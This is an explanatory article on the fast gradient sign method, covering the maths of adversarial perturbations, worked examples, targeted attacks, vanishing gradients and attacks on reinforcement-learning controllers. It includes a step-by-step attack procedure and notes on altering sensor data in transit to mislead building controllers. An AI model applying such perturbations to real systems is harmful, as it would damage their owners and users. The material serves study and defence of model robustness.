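# The fast gradient sign method: how it perturbs inputs, and why it carries over poorly to control

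## Adversarial examples, input gradients and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gives a wrong or harmful output. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is one of the simplest ways to make one. In a single step, it moves every number in the input by the same small amount, choosing for each number the direction, up or down, that makes the model do worse. In the paper's best-known demonstration, reprinted in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), the image-recognition network GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph as a panda. After each pixel is changed by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, the network labels it a gibbon with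 high confidence. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a single, much larger step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

In control systems, an attack can change almost every decision and still have little effect on the outcome. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked a neural network that decides when a building's battery charges and discharges. Their attacks were stronger than FGSM and altered about 99% of the network's decisions, yet electricity consumption rose only from 0.88 to between 0.91 and 0.93 times what the same building would use without the controller.

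Controllers can still be vulnerable. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) used several fast attacks to significantly degrade the energy management of an electric delivery vehicle, whose controller does not use images. FGSM works very well against policies that do read images. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) cut the scores of many Atari-playing networks by half or more by changing each pixel by a thousandth of its range.

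### Classifiers, losses and two gradients

A classifier takes an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set. A regression model instead returns a number on a continuous scale. A neural-network classifier passes the input through layers of arithmetic, whose adjustable numbers are called weights, and produces one score per label, called a logit. Wehrwein, in *Softmax, Regularization, Gradient Descent*, interprets logits as unnormalised log probabilities. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

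A loss is a number that measures how badly the output fits the right answer. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which for a single correct label is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. With the logits above, the loss is 0.41 if the first label is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, using a gradient that lists how fast the loss would change if each weight rose a little. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the layers, applying the chain rule of calculus at each one. *Adversarial Examples* (Pardo, 2020) gives the usual update, which is to repeatedly subtract a small multiple of the gradient from the current weights.

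The same backward pass can continue one stage further, to the input. The result is the input gradient, g, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input feature while the weights stay as they are. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two problems side by side. For weights θ, an input x with correct label y, and a perturbation δ added to the input:

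training: minimise loss(θ, x, y) over θ

attack: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, for δ within a permitted set Δ

A small example shows how the loss gradient with respect to the weights can differ from the gradient with respect to the input. Suppose a model has two inputs and a score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights (3, −1) and input (2, 5), so that z = 1. Let the loss be log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is small when z is large and positive. The slope of the loss with respect to z is then −0.27. The gradient for the weights is this slope times the input, or (−0.54, −1.34), and the gradient for the input is the slope times the weights, or (−0.81, 0.27). Training lowers the loss, so it would raise both weights. An attacker who wants to raise the loss but cannot change the weights would lower x₁ and raise x₂.

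### Norms and budgets

Without a limit on δ, the attack is trivial, since an attacker could replace the panda image with a photograph of a gibbon. The perturbation budget sets this limit, using a norm to measure the size of δ. Driscoll and Braun's *Vector and matrix norms* lists the properties that define a norm: it is never negative, it is zero only for the zero vector, it scales with the vector, and the norm of a sum never exceeds the sum of the norms.

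Three norms recur in work on adversarial examples. Take a perturbation of two features, δ = (0.3, −0.4).

| Norm | Rule | Size of (0.3, −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | add the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| L2 | ordinary straight-line length | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | take the largest absolute change | 0.4 |

FGSM uses the L-infinity norm, and its budget is ε (epsilon), the most that any single feature may change. The limit applies to each feature separately, so a large change in one does not use up the allowance of another. With ε = 0.4 the permitted perturbations of two features fill a square, and the corner (0.4, 0.4) is as acceptable as (0.4, 0), although its L1 norm is twice as large. An L2 limit would give a circle and an L1 limit a diamond, and in both of those a feature that moves a long way leaves less for the rest. (The ε in "ε-greedy exploration", the rate at which some learning agents try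 random actions, is an unrelated quantity with the same letter.)

The choice of norm changes what an attack looks like. Huang and colleagues compared L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks on Atari games. They set each budget to the size, in that norm, of a perturbation that changes every feature by ε. For d features, this is εd under L1, ε√d under L2 and ε under L-infinity. In Pong, the L-infinity attack changed pixels across the screen so faintly that the change vanished when they converted the image back to 8 bits. The best L1 attack added a fake ball below the real one. At equal ε, the L1 attacks did the most damage, but a person looking at the screen could notice them.

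For images, there is a decent argument for where to set ε. Goodfellow and colleagues note that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. They exceeded this bound on MNIST, using ε = 0.25, on the ground that each pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the altered digits. Both arguments rely on every pixel having the same units and range, whereas a vector that mixes temperature, price and battery charge has no common unit. Mądry and colleagues call the choice of Δ domain-specific.

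### From costly search to a single step

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early instances to 1988 and to 2004 work on linear spam filters. The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which reported them in deep image classifiers. Battista Biggio and colleagues independently developed a gradient-based attack the same year.

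Szegedy and colleagues tested an assumption most people would have made at the time, that a network which generalises well to new photographs should be stable under very small changes to a photograph it already classifies correctly. They picked a wrong label and looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would produce that label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they instead used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise c times the size of the perturbation plus the loss for the wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the method must also search for the value of the constant c that gives the smallest working perturbation. Each value tried requires another optimisation, and the whole search produces one adversarial example for one image.

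The search succeeded on every sample tested. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the perturbations it found had a standard deviation of about 0.06 and reduced accuracy to zero. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%. The direction of a perturbation evidently mattered far more than its size.

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a faster way to generate adversarial examples. Training a network on them looked like a way to make it more robust, but this requires fresh examples throughout training, and the L-BFGS search was too slow for that. Their replacement, δ = ε · sign(g), needs one backward pass. (They write η for the perturbation, and Szegedy and colleagues write r.) It also solves a different problem. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the outcome and minimised the size of the perturbation, whereas FGSM fixes the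 size and increases the loss as far as one step will take it, with no guarantee that the label changes.

### What the attacker knows and wants

FGSM is an evasion attack, meaning that it alters the inputs of a trained model, whereas a poisoning attack interferes with training. Evasion attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute g directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and may only be able to submit inputs and look at the outputs.

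Definitions of a black-box attacker differ. Huang and colleagues include an attacker who knows the target network's training environment, learning algorithm and architecture, and lacks only its random starting weights. Vassilev and colleagues would class that attacker as grey-box, their term for partial knowledge. The difference matters when comparing success rates, because a "black-box" result of this kind assumes the attacker already knows a good deal about the target.

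To attack a physical system, an attacker must know the controller's weights and also be able to alter the measurements before the controller receives them. Broda-Milian and colleagues suggest that weights could leak through a backup server or a compromised employee, and they name Modbus and DNP3 as communication protocols that let an intruder on the local network change sensor data in transit. An attacker may well have one kind of access without the other.

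Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. In an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the loss for the current label to change the output to anything else. In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for a particular label to produce that output. Which wrong animal comes out hardly matters for the panda image, but the choice of wrong output matters a great deal when controlling a battery, where the output closest to the correct one may be slightly faster charging and the furthest is full discharge.

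An attacker without the weights can still use FGSM by training a substitute model, computing the perturbation on that, and hoping that it also fools the target. The tendency of adversarial examples to do this is called transferability. Szegedy and colleagues gave the first evidence of it in deep networks, but transfer took a larger perturbation than the original network required. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Examples that fooled the first network every time produced an error rate of only 5.9% on the second, against about 2% on clean digits. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size left it at 2.7%.

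Transferability is a property of particular inputs and a pair of models, but people also ask whether a method "transfers" from image recognition to control. The two are separate, since a perturbation could transfer easily from one battery controller to another without harming either battery. "Carries over" is a less confusing phrase for the move between fields.

### Policies and the control loop

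A policy is the function that maps what a controller observes to an action, or to a probability for each available action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network trained by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Its input may be an image, as in the Atari games, or a short vector of measured quantities, called a state input. The battery controller that Broda-Milian and colleagues attacked receives 31 numbers, including outdoor temperature, humidity, solar irradiance, the carbon intensity of the grid, the electricity price, the battery's state of charge, and forecasts of several of these up to 24 hours ahead.

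A classifier handles each image and is done with it. A policy acts in a loop, and its actions help to determine what it observes next. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe formally what happens when an attacker tampers with the observations in such a loop. At each time step t:

1. The system is in its true state, sₜ.
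2. The attacker adds a perturbation, so the policy receives sₜ + δₜ.
3. The policy outputs an action, aₜ, on the basis of this false observation.
4. The system moves to a new state, sₜ₊₁, which depends on aₜ and on the true state sₜ.

An attacker who alters only observations can affect the system only through the policy's actions. Other researchers let an adversary change the system's dynamics, such as a robot's mass or the friction under it, or act on the system directly. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS reading. The error does not move the car, but the car may steer into a wall because of it.

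Suppose a heating controller aims for 20 degrees, the room is at 21, and an attacker makes the sensor report 19. The heater comes on when it should have stayed off. Ten minutes later the room is perhaps at 21.2 degrees, and the attacker has to falsify that new reading too. The only lasting effect of the first false reading is a little extra heat. The total harm depends on the heater, the room and how long the attacker keeps going, none of which appears in the policy's input gradient.

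Attacks on controllers therefore need two measurements. The action-change rate is the share of time steps at which the perturbation changes the chosen action. The performance loss is how much worse the system does over a whole run, as measured by its reward or cost function. The distinction is rarely necessary in image classification, because a change in the predicted label of a correctly classified image is itself the error that experimenters count.

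## How FGSM computes a perturbation

FGSM perturbs one input at a time, so an attacker targeting a controller repeats it with a new gradient at every time step. The ideal perturbation δ would raise the loss as much as the budget ε allows. Finding it exactly is usually impractical for a deep network, so FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation, for which the best δ can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

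### From the gradient to its sign

Write J(x) for the loss at input x, with the weights and the label held fixed. Close to x, a smooth loss is nearly linear, and its first-order Taylor expansion is

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g·δ

where g·δ stands for the sum g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … over all d features. The attacker cannot change J(x), so the task is to make g·δ as large as possible with every δᵢ between −ε and ε.

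Each feature appears in only one term of the sum and has its own limit, so the attacker can settle the features one by one:

- If gᵢ is positive, the term gᵢδᵢ grows with δᵢ. The best choice is δᵢ = ε, which adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss.
- If gᵢ is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. The two minus signs cancel, and the term again adds ε|gᵢ|.
- If gᵢ is zero, the feature makes no difference to the approximation. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, set sign(0) to 0, which leaves the feature alone.

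Together these choices give the FGSM formula and the gain it predicts:

δ = ε · sign(g)

predicted gain = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … ) = ε‖g‖₁

When the perturbation's L-infinity norm is limited to ε, FGSM increases the loss by approximately ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm of the gradient. The L1 norm is the dual of the L-infinity norm. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the error in this approximation is of order ε², and that any other perturbation within the limit can exceed FGSM's increase in loss by at most an amount of that order. When ε is small enough, halving it roughly halves the increase in loss and cuts the error to about a quarter. The proof does not establish how small ε must be, which depends on how sharply the loss curves.

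Lyu and colleagues also use the predicted gain for defence, adding it to the training loss as a penalty so that training favours weights that keep the gradient with respect to the input small. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) applies the same algebra to ordinary training to show that sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, is the steepest descent under an L-infinity limit.

FGSM linearises the cost around the input, as Huang and colleagues write. In the original paper, Goodfellow and colleagues write that they linearise it around the current value of the weights, but the weights stay fixed during the attack.

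### A worked example

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, computes one logit, z = w·x + b, and converts it to the probability of class 1 with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It predicts class 1 when z is positive and class 0 when z is negative.

In an example with four features, b = 0, the true class is 1 and ε = 0.2. The clean logit is 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the probability p of class 1 is 0.69 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.371. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is −(1 − p) = −0.31, and multiplying it by the weights gives g.

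| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weight w | 1.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Input gradient g | −0.465 | 0.620 | −0.155 | −0.310 |
| Perturbation δ | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Perturbed input x + δ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The new logit is 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2. The probability of class 1 falls to 0.45, and the model now predicts class 0. The permitted region has 16 corners, one for each combination of raising or lowering the features, and only this one takes the logit below zero. If the attacker gets only the least important feature wrong, by raising feature 3, the logit falls only to exactly 0.

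The absolute values of g sum to 1.55, so the predicted gain in the loss is 0.2 × 1.55 = 0.31. The loss actually rises from 0.371 to 0.798, a gain of 0.427. The prediction is too low because the loss gets steeper as the logit falls, and the gradient gives only the slope at the starting point.

The perturbation itself is still the worst possible one, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out for logistic regression in general. The loss depends on the input only through the logit z, and for a true class of 1 it rises whenever z falls, so maximising the loss means minimising z. Because z is linear in x, the argument about individual features applies to it exactly. The largest possible fall in z is ε‖w‖₁, here 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, which takes z from 0.8 to −0.2.

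If y is +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 0, the worst loss within the limit is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

(The version that Goodfellow and colleagues print also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is right only for y = +1.) Because the formula is exact, training on it prepares the model for the worst perturbation within the limit without generating any adversarial examples.

FGSM loses this exactness with three or more classes, because even a linear classifier then has one logit per class and the loss depends on all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues note that usually no single perturbation lines up with every class's weights, so the best direction can change partway through the step. Lyu and colleagues find a similar difficulty in linear regression with a matrix of weights, where the attacker has to maximise a convex function and there is no simple solution. In a deep network the logits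 are also nonlinear in the input, so how well FGSM works depends on how accurate its linear approximation of the loss is.

### What the sign discards

In the example, feature 2 affects the loss four times as strongly as feature 3, yet both move by 0.2. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives the more extreme example of the gradient (0.8, 10⁻⁸), whose sign is (1, 1). The second feature moves as far as the first, even though it has almost no effect on the loss.

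Under an L-infinity limit this is sensible, because the features do not share an allowance and even a minute gain is worth taking. Lyu and colleagues give a general formula that shows where the magnitudes go. For a limit of ε on the Lp norm of δ, the best size for each feature's change is

|δᵢ| = ε · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

When p is 2, the exponent is 1, and each feature moves in proportion to its gradient. As p grows towards infinity, the exponent shrinks to 0. Any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so every feature moves by ε. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and all the change goes to the feature with the largest gradient.

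Huang and colleagues' formulas for their three Atari attacks follow the same pattern:

- L-infinity: δ = ε · sign(g).
- L2: δ = ε√d · g/‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient itself and has the same straight-line length as an FGSM step.
- L1: take the features in order of decreasing |gᵢ| and push each to the end of its valid range, until the changes add up to εd.

In the worked example, ε√d is 0.4 and the L1 budget, εd, is 0.8. Raising feature 2 from 0.2 to 1.0, the top of its range from 0 to 1, happens to use that whole budget.

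| Limit | Perturbation | Fall in logit | New logit | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2) | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| L2 | (−0.219, 0.292, −0.073, −0.146) | 1.095 | −0.295 | 0.43 |
| L1 | (0, 0.8, 0, 0) | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0.31 |

The attacks fall in this order because, with these budgets, every perturbation within the L-infinity limit is also within the L2 limit, and every perturbation within the L2 limit is also within the L1 limit. So if the approximation is good and no step pushes a feature past the end of its range, the L1 attack does at least as much damage as the L2 attack, which does at least as much as FGSM. This is probably part of why the L1 attacks did the most damage in the Atari experiments. The three attacks do equal damage when all the gradient entries have the same magnitude. If only one of the four features mattered, the L2 step would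 lower the logit twice as far as FGSM, and the L1 step four times as far.

The L2 step lowers the logit by an extra 0.095 because it moves feature 2 by 0.292, which exceeds FGSM's limit of 0.2. Shrinking the whole step to meet that limit reduces the fall in the logit to 0.75. So if the limit applies to each feature separately, following the gradient is worse than following its sign, at least for a linear model.

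Papers name these variants inconsistently. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines a "fast gradient L2" method without the factor √d, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) repeats that definition. In the example, this version would lower the logit by only 0.55. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the same ε gives a step about 518 times shorter than the one Huang and colleagues use. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), which documents a widely used attack library, omits the sign function from its formula for FGSM. Taken literally, that formula makes the step size depend on the size of the gradient, so ε no longer limits the change in any feature.

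Some researchers think discarding the magnitudes is a mistake. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) surveys several proposals to replace the sign with a rescaled or raw gradient. The linear argument doesn't support these proposals, but a real loss is curved, so a feature with a tiny gradient may reach a point during the step where moving further lowers the loss. FGSM still moves that feature as far as any other.

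In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how much discarding the gradient's magnitudes matters when an attacker takes seven smaller steps instead of one. They attacked a network trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Sign steps pushed 86.9% of the pixel values to the perturbation limit and reduced accuracy to 43.2%. Raw-gradient steps pushed only 59.1% to the limit and reduced accuracy to 44.5%. The most effective method let a running total of raw gradients exceed the limit and clipped it only when applying it to the image, which reduced accuracy to 42.9%. The magnitudes evidently carry some useful information, but in this test using them lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points more than sign steps did.

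### Running the attack

In practice an attacker who has the model's weights follows six steps:

1. Choose the label whose loss the attack will raise.
2. Run the input forward through the model and compute the loss for that label.
3. Run backpropagation to the input to get g, leaving the weights unchanged.
4. Replace each entry of g with its sign.
5. Multiply by ε and add the result to the input.
6. Clip any feature that has left its valid range.

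Almost all of the computation is in the forward and backward passes through the network. Lyu and colleagues estimate that generating such a perturbation for every training example roughly doubles training time. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) removes the backward pass. Its algorithm reads the activations of a hidden layer during the forward pass, estimates g from them with a linear formula, and takes the sign of the estimate. An estimate with the wrong magnitudes still produces the right perturbation if its signs are correct.

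If the features in the worked example must lie between 0 and 1, clipping brings feature 4 back to 0 after FGSM moves it from 0.1 to −0.1. The logit then falls to −0.1 instead of −0.2, and the probability to 0.475, so the predicted class still changes. For a linear model, the clipped perturbation is still the worst one allowed, because each feature moves as far in the harmful direction as the perturbation bound and the valid range permit.

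*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives a clipping rule that keeps each pixel value between 0 and 255 and within ε of the original. FGSM takes one step and never moves a feature by more than ε, so only the 0-to-255 limit can affect its result. Clipping is optional in the cleverhans library, so two experimenters can report FGSM results at the same ε after running slightly different attacks. Papernot and colleagues ask users to report their settings for this sort of reason.

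The choice of label in step 1 matters mainly when the model misclassifies the input, because otherwise the true label and the model's prediction are the same. For a misclassified input, raising the loss for the true label pushes the input further from the right answer, whereas raising the loss for the predicted label may correct the model's prediction.

The choice of label can also distort an evaluation. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained an image classifier, Inception v3, on clean ImageNet photographs and FGSM examples built from the true labels. The trained network correctly classified 76.6% of clean test images and between 86.2% and 88.7% of images altered by FGSM, so the attack seemed to improve its accuracy. They suggest that a single step based on the true label changes the image in such a simple and predictable way that the network can learn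 to recover the label from the perturbation, an effect they call label leaking. The effect disappeared when they used attacks that did not depend on the true label, and they recommend using the model's most likely label instead.

A control policy has no true label, so Huang and colleagues instead use the action the policy weights most heavily, assuming that a well-trained policy usually chooses well.

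### Aiming for a particular label

A targeted attack lowers the loss for the label that the attacker wants, so the sign reverses:

δ = −ε · sign(gradient of the loss for the target label)

Lowering the cross-entropy loss for a label is the same as raising the label's probability. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) gives both the untargeted and targeted FGSM formulas for neural networks that identify radio transmitters, and they differ only in the sign and the label.

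With two classes the two attacks are identical. In the worked example, the gradient of the loss for class 0 is 0.69 times the weights, and stepping against it gives the same δ as before. With more classes they separate. Take again the logits 2, 1 and 0, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and suppose the first label is correct. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is that label's probability, minus 1 for the label in the loss:

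| Loss that the attacker uses | Slope for logit 1 | Slope for logit 2 | Slope for logit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1, to raise (untargeted) | −0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Label 3, to lower (targeted) | 0.67 | 0.24 | −0.91 |

The untargeted attack gives nearly three times as much weight to raising the second logit as to raising the third, because the second label is already more probable. It therefore tends to produce the wrong label that was most probable at the start. The targeted attack pushes the second logit down and the third up.

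In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues consider targeting either a random label or the least likely label according to the model. Their other paper explains the appeal of the least likely label. ImageNet has many similar categories, so an untargeted attack may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another, whereas the least likely label for a dog might be an aeroplane. A single step is much less likely to produce such a distant label than to produce any wrong label.

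### When the gradient vanishes

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a very small gradient should work as well as a large one. Multiplying every entry of g by a billionth, for example, leaves the perturbation unchanged. The method fails only when the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero and the attack then adds nothing to the input.

The computed gradient can be zero when a model is extremely confident. In logistic regression with a true class of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit is −(1 − p). At a logit of 20, the true slope is about −2 × 10⁻⁹, but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to 1. A program that computes 1 − p directly therefore gets 0, which makes the whole input gradient 0. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) notes that taking the sign cannot repair a gradient once it has fallen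 below the available precision.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, showed how misleading the result can be. Other researchers had proposed protecting networks by saturating their internal units, which means driving them to the flat ends of their response curves. Brendel and Bethge trained small networks this way, and FGSM seemed almost ineffective against them. It reduced an ordinary sigmoid network's accuracy from 98% to 2.5%, but the saturated network's accuracy only from 97.2% to 96.6%. But for 97.9% of the images, every entry of the saturated network's gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged.

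They then computed the gradient on a copy of the network with gentler response curves, which barely changed the activations but kept the gradient above zero. When they applied the resulting perturbations to the original saturated network, its accuracy fell to 1.7%. A similar correction reduced accuracy under attack from 98.0% to 8.4% in networks that use ReLUs, another common type of unit. The first attack had failed for numerical reasons, even though the networks were vulnerable.

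Rescaling the logits before the softmax is a more general remedy. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace much of the numerical error to the gap between the two largest logits. They divide all the logits by this gap and multiply by a constant chosen to minimise the error. The attacker rescales the logits only while computing the gradient and leaves the target model unchanged.

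FGSM also gets no useful gradient from a policy that outputs only its chosen action, because a small change in the input usually leaves the action, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Huang and colleagues got around this by applying a softmax to the scores used to choose the action.

FGSM can fail even after the logits are rescaled. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* examines defensive distillation, a training method that left one network with logits about 80 times larger than usual and gradients that almost always rounded to zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made the slower L-BFGS attack work again, but FGSM still failed, and the paper does not explain why. The paper's own stronger attacks found an adversarial example for every image.

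## Why one untargeted step is enough to fool many classifiers

An FGSM step raises the loss by roughly ε‖g‖₁, a sum over every input feature. An image has so many features that the sum can be large even when ε and the entries of g are tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is the main reason adversarial examples exist. This "linear explanation" led them to FGSM, and they took the method's success as evidence for the explanation. Later work has shown that the explanation is incomplete, although a single step does fool many classifiers.

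### Many small changes add up

A linear unit outputs the weighted sum w·x of its n inputs. If the average absolute size of its weights is m, FGSM moves the output by ε‖w‖₁ = εmn, as it does the logit in logistic regression. Each input moves by at most ε regardless of n, but the movement of the output grows with n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If ε is 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and m is 0.01, the output moves by 5.9. In a two-class model, a logit change of that size turns odds of 365 to 1 in favour of a label into even odds.

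Random noise of the same size moves the output far less. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each input moves up or down by ε, and every weight has size 0.01. About half the changes raise the output and half lower it, so they nearly cancel, leaving a remainder that grows with √n, which is 388 here. The output typically moves by about 0.015 and stays within 0.05 of its original value in 99.9% of draws. The FGSM step moves it 388 times as far as typical noise does.

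With few inputs, FGSM's advantage over random changes is much smaller. In the earlier four-feature example, FGSM lowers the logit by 1.0, while random changes of the same size typically move it by 0.55.

### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on small image classifiers with no defences. The softmax classifier in their tests is linear up to its logits. Each hidden unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network is much less linear, because its units respond strongly only near particular points in input space.

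| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The two values of ε are on different scales. On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the pixel range. Preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 data a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

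The RBF network made many mistakes but with almost no confidence, which fits the view that linear behaviour causes confident errors far from the training data. This is weak evidence, though, because the network was also a much less capable classifier, with an average confidence of only 60.6% on clean digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the perturbation matters or only its size. If only size mattered, training on noisy images should help a network resist FGSM. They trained maxout networks on MNIST with two kinds of noise and compared them with a network trained on FGSM examples.

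| Added to the training images | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| +ε or −ε at random for each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| A random amount between −ε and ε for each pixel | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM perturbations | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Adding noise to the training images made almost no difference. The noise has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum, so it rarely made an image harder to learn from and sometimes made it easier. The network trained on FGSM examples was also larger than the original, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, but size alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The 17.9% figure measures resistance to the single-step attack used in training, and stronger attacks can still fool networks trained this way.

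### Any wrong label will do

Counting any wrong label as a success also raises FGSM's success rates. An untargeted attack succeeds when the input crosses any boundary of the correct label's region, and for an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 labels, 999 are wrong for a given image.

For a linear classifier, the ε needed to reach a particular wrong label is the gap between its logit and the correct label's, divided by the L1 norm of the difference between their weights. Suppose three wrong labels have gaps of 1, 4 and 6, and the norm is 20 in each case. Reaching them takes an ε of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3, respectively. An untargeted attack needs only 0.05, a sixth of what an attack aimed at the third label needs.

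Single-step attacks aimed at a chosen label are less reliable. Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and took one gradient step to make a CIFAR-10 network classify the result as a chosen class. The step always worked for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes, and the average success rate over the ten classes was 75.3%.

The choice of label matters less when an attack takes many steps. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, ran iterative attacks on image classifiers and found that targeted attacks needed only modestly larger perturbations than untargeted ones. The difference shrank as image resolution rose. So for large images, distant labels are probably hard for FGSM to reach more because it takes a single step in a fixed direction than because those labels are far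 away.

### Does vulnerability grow with the number of inputs?

The change in output, εmn, grows with n. Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the original output, w·x, also grows with n if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio of the change to the original output then stays the same, so larger images aren't necessarily easier to attack.

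They tested this by training two linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, one on the original 28 by 28 images and the other on versions enlarged to 200 by 200, which have 51 times as many pixels. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives a change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra pixels barely helped the attacker.

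Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights all of the right half about equally. Although the model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, an attacker must change every pixel in the right half by half its range to reach the boundary. This turns the right half grey, so a person could not name the class either.

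These results show that linearity and many inputs are not enough to cause adversarial examples. They do not settle whether the number of inputs matters for neural networks, whose weights may scale differently.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) worked out that scaling in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Networks usually start training with random weights whose typical size is 1/√n for a unit with n inputs, which stops signals from growing or shrinking as they pass through the layers. Substituting 1/√n for m turns εmn into ε√n. With ε at 1/255, the output moves by about 1.5 for the 224 by 224 image and 0.22 for a 32 by 32 image. The output therefore moves only seven times as far for the larger image, even though it has 49 times as many inputs.

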